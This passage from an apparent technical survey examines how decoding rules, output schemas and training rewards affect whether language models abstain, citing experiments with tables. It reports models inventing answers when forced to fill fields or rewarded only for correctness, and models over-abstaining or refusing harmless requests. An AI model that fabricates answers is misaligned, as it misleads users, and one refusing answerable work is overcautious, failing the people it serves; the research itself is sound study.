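The weights depend on how uncertain the model is about the next token, compared with its uncertainty when placeholders replace the question and passage. If neither the question nor the passage gives the model much information, w₁ and w₂ are small and the abstention prompt has the most influence on the next token.

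To test this, Kim and colleagues selected questions that a model could or couldn't answer from memory, and paired them with relevant or irrelevant passages. The model should abstain only when it can't answer from memory and the passage is irrelevant, which was true of a quarter of the questions. These are the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct on one collection, Natural Questions.

| Method | F1 for answering | F1 for abstaining | Correct answers, as a share of all questions |
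|---|---|---|---|
| Passage, no abstention instruction | 57.3 | 2.2 | 50.0% |
| Abstention instruction | 60.2 | 52.1 | 38.4% |
| Most certain of the three prompts, chosen at the first token | 69.3 | 54.9 | 49.0% |
| Mixed scores | 72.1 | 55.5 | 52.3% |

The instruction produced nearly all of the improvement in abstention. But on its own it made the model abstain on many questions it could have answered, and the decoder mainly helped by recovering those answers. Choosing one prompt at the first token and keeping it for the rest of the response gave most of the same benefit. This is consistent with other evidence that the opening of a response usually determines whether a model declines.

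The mixed decoder also did better than a model fine-tuned to abstain on the same kind of questions, which scored 66.4 for answering and 43.9 for abstaining. The mixed decoder takes about twice as much computation as greedy decoding, and Kim and colleagues tested it only on short answers from models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Because it changes the prompt as well as the decoding rule, its results don't measure a decoding bias in the sense of R − D.

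Similar arithmetic can make a model decline less often. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) aims to correct mistaken refusals of harmless requests. Its method runs the model with and without a system prompt that strongly encourages refusal, then subtracts one set of token probabilities from the other to identify the tokens that lead to a refusal. The decoder can then adjust those tokens' probabilities during generation.

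## Required output formats and forced length

Software that uses a model's output usually needs it in a fixed layout, most commonly JSON, a text format made of named fields and values. Developers list the permitted fields and values in a schema, and constrained decoding guarantees that the output fits it. If the schema has no place for "I don't know", the model can't abstain, even if it assigns a high probability to abstaining.

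### How constrained decoding works

Before each token, the software finds the tokens that could still lead to an output that fits the schema. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. In the notation of Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, the new probability of an allowed token is

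q(token) = p(token) / α

where p is the model's own probability and α, the "feasible mass", is the total probability of all the allowed tokens.

Suppose a support call has no transcript, and a model has to report the customer's mood. It gives a probability of 0.70 to saying that it can't tell, 0.20 to "negative" and 0.10 to "positive". The schema has a single field that accepts only "negative" or "positive", so α is 0.30. "Negative" rises to 0.67 (0.20/0.30) and "positive" to 0.33. The model now answers every time, although D is 0.70, so the decoder alone produces a bias against declining, with R − D equal to −0.70.

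Adding a value for declining doesn't always remove the bias, because the decoder blocks invalid outputs one token at a time. Suppose a field for a price trend accepts "rise", "fall", "no change" and "insufficient data". The model gives a probability of 0.40 to "insufficient data", 0.10 to "no change" and 0.50 to "no data", which isn't on the list. It therefore puts 0.90 on declining. The decoder allows "no" as the first word, with its full probability of 0.60, because "no change" begins that way. It then blocks "data", leaving only "change". The output is "no change" 60% of the time and "insufficient data" only 40% of the time. Rescaling the probabilities of whole outputs instead of single tokens would give "insufficient data" 80% of the time (0.40/0.50), but *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) notes that exact sampling of that kind is intractable.

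A mask can also make declining more likely. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.50 to "frustrated", 0.20 to "negative" and 0.30 to "unknown", and the schema accepts only the last two, the probability of declining rises from 30% to 60%. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a related effect in which several models stopped calling outside tools once a JSON schema was applied, because the mask blocked the tokens that begin a tool call.

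### PhantomFill

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested how 13 models fill in forms when the input doesn't contain the answer. One task used 40 social media posts that showed engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but none of the replies themselves. The models had to describe how people were reacting, in one of three formats:

- two to four sentences of free text;
- a JSON schema in which every field could hold "insufficient_evidence" or null, the JSON value for "nothing";
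- a JSON schema that required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative reaction.

The table gives the share of responses that invented a reaction.

| Model | Free text | JSON with a way to decline | JSON without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine open models (0.8 to 26 billion parameters) | 65% to 100% | 60% to 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
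| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |

In these tests, the prompt requested the schema but nothing enforced it, so the models could reply in prose instead. Haiku did so in all 40 trials, explaining why it couldn't fill in the required fields honestly, and Opus did the same in 39 of 53. A strict mask over the whole output would have prevented these replies.

GPT-5.5's jump from 2% to 100% is not evidence of a decoding bias, because the prompt changed too. A request alone was enough to stop the model from abstaining. Smaller differences in the table deserve less weight, because a judge model scored the free text while a program checked the JSON fields.

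Usman then enforced the schema on five of the open models. They invented a reaction in 98% to 100% of trials when the schema gave them no way to decline, and in 100% when it did. In about 200 trials where the decoder allowed "insufficient_evidence" or null, no model used either value for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction. Two models used them a total of 12 times for the level of controversy, a less important field. Usman concludes that the models detect the option but don't use it where that would mean giving no answer.

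A simpler explanation is that the same five models had already invented a reaction in 82% to 100% of their free-text responses, so the mask had few abstentions to remove. The rerun shows that permitting a value for declining doesn't make a model use it. Measuring how much the mask itself suppresses abstention would require a model that abstains in free text, such as GPT-5.5, which Usman didn't run with enforcement.

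The type of field also mattered. In a second task, with 20 support tickets whose calls had no transcript, GPT-5.5 invented a customer sentiment from the fixed list in all 20 trials, but it never invented a quotation and wrote "no quote available" instead. A model can abstain in a compulsory field only if the field accepts any text or its list includes a suitable value. The three Claude models invented nothing on the tickets in any format, including Sonnet, which had invented the reactions of a crowd 90% of the time. When the transcript was present, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models filled in every field correctly, so they weren't just avoiding the form.

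Prompt instructions did little to prevent invention when JSON fields were required. Telling models not to infer sentiment lowered invention in free text from 39% to 4% in an earlier version of the task, but with required fields the same instruction had no effect on four of six models (ten trials each). It worked completely for one open model, phi-4, which filled its fields with nulls. The schema didn't permit nulls, so a decoder that enforced it would have blocked them.

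### Declining to call a tool

Many assistants can call tools, such as a weather service or a calendar. The model has to pick the right tool for a request, or no tool if none is suitable. Developers often restrict its output to a list of tool names to prevent misspelled or invented ones.

Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, measured how this restriction affects declining when "None" is always on the list. The test used 200 user requests, each in two versions. In one, a suitable tool was among ten candidates. In the other, ten different candidates were on offer and none was suitable, so the right answer was "None". Three small Qwen3 models answered in English and Korean, at a temperature of zero, under three conditions with identical prompts:

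- free generation of up to 256 tokens;
- the same, but stopping at the end of the first line;
- one line, with a mask that allowed only the ten names and "None".

A grammar controls both which tokens can appear and where the output ends. The middle condition separates these two effects, which would be combined in a comparison of only the first and last conditions. The figures below are percentage-point changes in correct abstentions.

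| Model and language | Effect of stopping early | Effect of the mask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | −6.0 | −23.5 | −29.5 |
| 0.6B, Korean | −20.0 | +19.5 | −0.5 |
| 1.7B, English | −2.5 | −24.0 | −26.5 |
| 1.7B, Korean | −11.5 | −13.0 | −24.5 |
| 4B, English | 0.0 | −8.8 | −8.8 |
| 4B, Korean | −0.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 |

The total effect was clearly negative in four of the six cases and clearly positive in none. Each effect is the difference between two greedy decoders, not an estimate of R − D, but the weights and prompt were fixed, so the decoding rule caused it.

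The mask reduced abstentions even though "None" was available. Under greedy decoding, a mask changes the first token only if it blocks the most probable one. Suppose a model gives 0.50 to "The", as in "The answer is None", 0.30 to the name of a tool and 0.20 to "None". The model would have abstained without the mask, but it names the tool when "The" is blocked. An exploratory analysis by Lee fits this account. The drop in abstentions was unrelated to the share of probability that the mask blocked until that share reached about 0.48, and rose steeply above it.

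The smallest model's gain of 19.5 points in Korean came instead mostly from the mask repairing garbled output. Across the experiment, the mask turned 698 wrong responses into correct abstentions, and 545 of those had contained no readable answer before.

The restriction also made the models better at choosing a tool when one was suitable, by 10 to 63 points in total. They named tools more often whether or not a suitable one was available. Accuracy averaged over both kinds of request rose by 7.7 points, so a developer who looked only at that average would miss the lost abstentions. Some of the gain may come from the scoring, which marked any response that mentioned two or more candidate tools as wrong. For the 4B model in English, stopping early accounted for 53.7 of the 59.6 points gained, perhaps because its longer explanations mentioned several tools.

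### Why the results differ

Both experiments enforced a format that included a way to decline, but the models declined at very different rates. The models in *PhantomFill* never declined on the fields that mattered, while Lee's models correctly chose "None" on 36% to 64% of the requests with no suitable tool. Lee's prompts told the models to reply "None" when no tool fitted, and the prompts for the unanswerable requests included two worked examples that ended in "None". Such a prompt raises the probability of declining before the mask applies. The models that Usman tested with enforcement rarely abstained even in free text.

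Studies disagree on whether asking for an output format or enforcing it lowers accuracy more. Lee and colleagues found that asking six open models for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and that enforcing the format lowered it by only another 1.6. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the reverse for three open models. Asking for JSON lowered accuracy little or not at all, while enforcement lowered it by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

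The choice of models and problems probably explains much of this disagreement. Qwen3-8B, which appears in both studies, lost about 9 points on competition mathematics when prompted for JSON and nearly 16 when the decoder also enforced the format. The small losses in *Inference for Reasoning Models* come from grade-school problems, which require less reasoning that a format could disrupt. Averages also hide extreme cases, such as GPT-5.4-nano, which lost 59 points on competition mathematics when its output had to be valid XML.

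These accuracy figures don't measure the effect on abstention. Every question in those tests had an answer, and the format affected only how the model wrote it. A fixed list of sentiments or tool names, by contrast, limits which answers the model can give, so it can prevent the model from abstaining at all without changing its accuracy on answerable questions.

### Minimum length and token biases

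A minimum-length setting, a very simple form of constrained decoding, gives the end-of-sequence token (EOS) a probability of zero until the output reaches a chosen number of tokens. This makes an empty output impossible, but it barely affects whether a chat model starts to say "I don't know", because EOS already has very little probability at the first step.

Forced length takes effect after the model writes "I don't know." The model then has to keep writing, and may explain why it doesn't know or add a guess. If it declines 40% of the time and adds a guess in a quarter of those answers, it declines without guessing 30% of the time and declines and then guesses 10% of the time. Whether R falls depends on whether the judge counts a decline followed by a guess as declining.

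A token bias is a number that the decoder adds to one token's score before the softmax. A bias of b multiplies the token's odds by e^b. If EOS has a probability of 0.90 after "I don't know.", a bias of −2 lowers it to 0.55, so the model continues 45% of the time instead of 10%. A positive bias on EOS makes the model more likely to stop after a short decline.

Biases on ordinary words can change whether a model declines, but only crudely. If a model has a 0.25 probability of declining with a response that starts with "I", a 0.15 probability of declining with one that starts with "Unfortunately", and a 0.60 probability of answering, banning "Unfortunately" lowers the rate of declining from 40% to 29% (0.25/0.85). Banning "I" as well would remove the remaining declines, but it would also block answers that start with "I" and any later use of the word.

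Lee's experiment ended outputs early instead of prolonging them. Stopping at the first line lowered correct abstentions by up to 20 points and never raised them, so a length limit can also reduce abstentions.

Schemas often impose a minimum length implicitly. A JSON grammar blocks EOS until the object is complete. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide for developers, warns that in an older JSON mode a model may produce endless whitespace if the prompt doesn't ask for JSON. This is probably because the mask blocks ordinary prose and EOS, while JSON permits spaces almost anywhere. A schema can also require a list to have at least one item, which prevents the model from declining with an empty list.

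### Giving the model a way to decline

The most direct remedy is to let each field hold null or a value such as "insufficient information". In *PhantomFill*, this lowered GPT-5.5's rate of invention from 100% to 0%. The rate stayed at 92% or above for eight of the nine open models and fell from 100% to 60% for the largest. The schemas were again requested in the prompt but not enforced, so these figures include any effect of changing the prompt.

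Sanaei and Rajabzadeh (2025), in *Depth and Autonomy*, found a stronger effect when they asked models to list items from a seventh-century letter. Without an option to abstain, the models produced spurious items to meet the requested number. With a suitable option, they declined almost every time, even when the requested range excluded zero. Models can decline too rarely or too often when given a way to do so, as with "Unknown" in multiple-choice questions. Developers therefore need to test the option on inputs with and without an answer.

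*ExtractBench* (2026), which tests data extraction from business documents, gives credit for a correct null and counts an invented value in a blank field as an error. But if the document does contain the value, a null counts as the same error as a wrong value. A system therefore scores best by returning null only when the field is more likely to be blank than the system's best guess is to be right.

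Commercial interfaces support null values but don't add them automatically. OpenAI requires developers to mark every field as required and suggests allowing null where a value is optional. Its guide also warns that the model may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the equivalent guide for Claude, permits optional fields but limits a request to 24 of them and to 16 fields that accept more than one type, such as text or null. For schemas that exceed these limits, it recommends making fields required where possible, which could remove opportunities for the model to abstain.

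The order of fields may also matter. Anthropic's system writes required fields before optional ones, so an optional "insufficient evidence" field would come after the model had filled in the required answers. Putting a required field about the available evidence first would let the later values depend on it. Field names also affect the output. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, replaced the field name "steps" with an instruction to reason step by step. On grade-school mathematics, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 81% to 89% but lowered Llama-3.2-3B's from 61% to 48%. Neither reordering nor renaming fields has a measured effect on abstention.

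### Separate channels for refusals

OpenAI and Anthropic both let a safety refusal bypass the schema. OpenAI returns the refusal in a separate "refusal" field, which *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* presented as a way for software to detect refusals. Anthropic sets the response's stop reason to "refusal", and according to its guide, the refusal message takes precedence over the schema.

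Both guides describe these channels only for safety refusals. A model can skip the required format when it judges a request harmful, but when it lacks the information, it can abstain only within that format, and only if the developer has provided a way to do so. Constrained decoding in these systems can therefore suppress abstention without suppressing safety refusals. Neither company publishes figures on how often this happens.

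### Free text first, formatting afterwards

Another remedy is to let the model answer in free text, then convert the answer to the required format. Reddy and colleagues have the model write an unconstrained draft, then give it that draft before applying the mask that enforces the format. In one example, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return only a JSON object. Constrained decoding alone gave 27, an intermediate result, but with a draft the model gave the correct answer, 14. Across six models and four sets of problems, drafts raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5%.

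Lee and colleagues also recovered most of the lost accuracy by separating the two steps or letting the model reason before its formatted answer. In *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), a small model filled in calendar requests correctly 91.5% of the time when the prompt asked for JSON, but 48.0% when the decoder enforced the same schema. Nearly all the errors were wrong meeting lengths, such as 180 minutes instead of 30. Reformatting the unconstrained output afterwards kept accuracy at 91.5%.

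These gains are in accuracy, and none of the three studies measured abstention. A draft also can't help the model decline if the schema has no option for declining. Even if the model writes in its draft that the replies are missing, the mask in the second step gives every token outside the list a probability of zero, so the model still has to pick a sentiment. The same is true of hidden reasoning, which Anthropic leaves unconstrained before applying the schema to the final response. If the schema includes "insufficient evidence", that value should be much more probable when the model has already written in its draft that the evidence is insufficient.

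## How much of the reluctance to decline comes from training

The reverse of the fixed-weights test keeps the decoding rule and changes the weights, for example by comparing one model before and after a stage of training. If the rule is pure sampling, any change in how often the model declines reflects a change in its probabilities.

On many unanswerable questions, the commit–abstain margin favoured answering before any decoding rule had picked a token, which suggests that the preference comes from training. The margin doesn't explain why training would produce it.

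### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the reluctance to decline to two stages of training. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to match the distribution of a huge body of text. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't infer the ones it has barely seen. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the paper's theory predicts that a model fresh from pretraining will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The result holds for well-calibrated models and doesn't depend on next-token prediction, which counts against blaming left-to-right generation.

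The error rate in this theory is the total probability that the model assigns to false statements, so it describes pure sampling. Searching for the most probable response could produce fewer errors, because the search returns "I don't know" whenever that response is more probable than any single date.

Post-training, the second stage, turns the model into an assistant and could teach it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because developers want high scores on tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" always scores 0, so guessing is better even when p is 1/365. They reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

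They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a t of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for 0.75, which doesn't match its formula.) With a t of 0.75, a guess that has a 60% chance of being right scores −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain.

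This shows what an ideal test-taker would do, but not how strongly scoring affects real models. Reinforcement learning provides a direct test because the score is the training signal.

### Changing the reward

Two groups trained the same small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a method called GRPO. The model writes several responses to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, and Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, both compared two rewards:

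- a binary reward, which treats abstentions and wrong answers alike;
- a ternary reward, which gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

The table shows how often the models abstained. The results from Wei and colleagues are averages over four sets of questions, and the models had no access to retrieved documents. The results from Gao and colleagues are for Natural Questions.

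| Study and model | Before this training | Binary reward | Ternary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, Llama | 14.8% | 0.0% | 48.5% |
| Wei and colleagues, Qwen | 15.9% | 0.8% | 68.5% |
| Gao and colleagues, Llama | 6.0% | 0.0% | 53.6% |
| Gao and colleagues, Qwen | 32.5% | 0.0% | 83.0% |

Switching the reward changed the abstention rate by 48 to 83 percentage points. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 changed it by at most 7.4 points in tests by Ling and colleagues, although those tests used different models and questions.

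Suppose that in a group of eight responses, two are correct, four are wrong and two abstain. With a binary reward of 1 or 0, the average is 0.25, so the abstentions are below average and become less probable. With the ternary reward, the average is −0.25, so the abstentions are above average and become more probable. If no response in the group is correct, the binary reward gives all of them the same score and the model learns nothing from that question. The binary reward therefore never encourages abstention.

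Both groups also saw abstentions almost disappear from the responses sampled during training with the binary reward. The zeros in the table are therefore unlikely to come from greedy decoding leaving out abstentions that were still fairly probable under the model.

In tests by Gao and colleagues, the binary reward raised Llama's share of correct answers from 38.7% to 56.3%, while the ternary reward lowered it to 34.9%. But the model trained with the binary reward never abstained and answered the other 43.7% of questions wrongly, compared with 11.5% for the model trained with the ternary reward. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still choose the binary-reward model.

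### When models learn to abstain too much

The reward for abstaining can also be too high. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical questions with four ordinary options and an "I don't know" option. They gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns r, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2.

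| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite-3.3-2B abstained | Qwen-3-4B abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

When abstaining earns a reward of −0.5, a random guess among four options does as well on average, so it makes sense that neither model abstained. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little, but the overall trend is clear.

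The models probably differ because Granite was less accurate before training, answering 46.8% of the questions correctly compared with Qwen's 67.5%. If Granite answered everything at that accuracy, its average reward would be about −0.06, so it would do better by always abstaining when the reward for abstaining was 0 or 0.3. Qwen would average 0.35 by answering everything, slightly more than the highest reward for abstaining.

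Always abstaining is still a poor policy for a model that could answer half the questions correctly. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how training can get stuck there. In their simplified model, a single score sets the probability of answering, and each training update to that score is multiplied by

P(answer) × P(abstain)

The product of the probabilities of answering and declining is 0.25 when the two are equally likely, but about 0.001 when the model answers one time in a thousand. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which should pull the model back towards answering. But this product also multiplies the penalty's effect, so the pull nearly vanishes when the model rarely answers.

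The proof requires that answering everything score worse than abstaining, that abstaining be a separate action, and that the decision depend on limited information shared across questions. It doesn't cover an ordinary Transformer, which uses the same weights to write answers and abstentions. Still, in an experiment, training made a 1.5-billion-parameter model stop answering questions that it could still solve within ten steps.

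GRPO can also change the intended confidence threshold for answering. It divides the rewards in a group by their spread, so if only one of eight responses gives an answer and the rest decline, a wrong answer counts the same whether the penalty is 1 or 4.5. A penalty of 4.5 should teach the model to answer only when it is at least 82% confident, but when answers are this rare, GRPO encourages any answer with more than a 50% chance of being right.

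Gao and colleagues identify another cause, which they call the abstention trap. Early in training, most groups that mix abstentions with other responses contain no correct answer, so nearly every update involving abstention reinforces it. Their remedy penalizes abstaining as heavily as a wrong answer if at least one response in the group is correct, and gives it the full reward if none is. They also begin with a training stage aimed mostly at improving the answers. On Natural Questions, the resulting Llama model abstained 40.6% of the time and answered 42.7% correctly, compared with 34.9% under the ternary reward.

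But this rule can encourage risky guesses. A model with a 10% chance of being right on each of eight samples will get at least one right 57% of the time, and training then treats abstaining as a mistake. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, uses a more gradual reward: one minus the estimated chance of success, minus a penalty that varies between batches to prevent collapse.

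### Scale and reasoning training

These experiments deliberately targeted abstention. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of more ordinary training. They combined 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. They sampled most responses at a temperature of 0.8 and measured how often models abstained when they should have.

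Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference to abstention, while later stages of training mattered more. The Tülu 3 models were tested after each of three stages: imitating example responses, learning from preferences between responses, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The first two stages improved abstention on most types of question, and the last made it worse. But abstention on questions with missing context fell sharply in the first stage, perhaps because the examples included few such questions.

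Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary chat models that developers had built them from, even on mathematics and science questions. Their reasoning often included expressions of doubt, but they still gave definite final answers.

The Tülu comparison is the cleaner test of training, because the reasoning models also had a different output procedure. The software forced them to give a final answer after 4,000 tokens of reasoning. Raising that limit generally didn't help them abstain, so cutting the reasoning short is unlikely to explain the drop in abstention.

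Training a model to reason doesn't always reduce abstention. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that o1-preview and o1-mini declined more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on a test of short factual questions. OpenAI suggests the o1 models may use their reasoning to detect gaps in their knowledge. That might help more with obscure facts than with missing details, which a model can fill in with an assumption.

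OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper by Kalai and colleagues, gives figures for a later SimpleQA comparison of two small reasoning models from the same company.

| Model | Abstained | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini. With a one-point penalty for errors, however, gpt-5-thinking-mini averages −0.04 per question and o4-mini averages −0.51. A model can therefore reason before answering and still abstain often. The figures don't show which part of training caused the difference.

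### Differences between released models

Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, found similar differences across 25 models. They asked for a short description of a randomly chosen subject, such as a person or a painting, including three specific facts. Each model answered 150 questions in each of ten runs. These are some of the abstention rates:

| Model | Abstained |
|---|---|
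| GPT-oss-20b | 55.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 37.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% |
| GPT-5 | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% |

These are all autoregressive models, so generating text from left to right can't by itself prevent a model from abstaining. Differences in knowledge don't fully explain the range either. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave a description that broadly matched the subject on 38.8% of questions. On the rest, Llama abstained about half the time, while Gemma nearly always made something up.

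Robertson and colleagues ran each model with its default settings, so decoding may have contributed to the gap. At a temperature of 1, the usual top-p settings change the choice of opening too little to explain a gap of 50 points. A low default temperature could have a larger effect on a model whose probability is closely divided between openings. Training is still the most likely main cause, but this comparison can't measure its share.

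The prompt and the type of question also affect whether a model seems too willing to answer or too cautious. In *AbstentionBench*, GPT-4o was one of the two best models on average but still answered many questions it shouldn't have. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gave models documents with flaws such as contradictions or missing facts, and a list of codes for declining. In its single-document test, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it also declined more than 60% of the answerable ones.

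### How training and decoding interact

A decoding rule can exaggerate or hide the effects of training, so training doesn't account for a fixed share of how often a model declines. Suppose a model chooses between one answer and one way of declining, and training raises the probability of declining from 0.45 to 0.55. Under pure sampling, the model then declines 10 percentage points more often, but under greedy decoding it goes from never declining to always declining. If training instead raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.40, the model declines 35 points more often under pure sampling and still never declines under greedy decoding.

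Wei and colleagues found that training changed how taking a majority vote over several responses affected abstention. With the original Llama model, using more responses raised the abstention rate. After training that rewarded only correct answers, the rate stayed near zero however many responses they used, because there were almost no abstentions left for the vote to amplify.

Sampling also affects what a model learns, because reinforcement learning can reward only the responses the model produces. Jha and colleagues encountered this problem with open-ended mathematics questions, where Granite wrote "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time, even when prompted to do so unless it was certain. At that rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight responses would contain an abstention. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, the model never abstained in the test.

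The researchers then fine-tuned Granite on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the correct answers, before reinforcement learning. This time it abstained on 39% of the questions, even with a lower reward of −0.5, but got only 35% right, compared with 66% for the model trained by reinforcement learning alone.

Truncated sampling during training could make the problem worse by removing rare abstentions before training can reward them. A decoding setting would then have a lasting effect on the weights. None of these experiments tested this.

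Che and colleagues propose taking the decision to abstain out of training. As in the second experiment by Guo and colleagues, the model learns to state its confidence in every answer, and the system withholds answers whose confidence falls below a threshold. In tests by Che and colleagues, this improved accuracy and calibration, and the system answered more questions.
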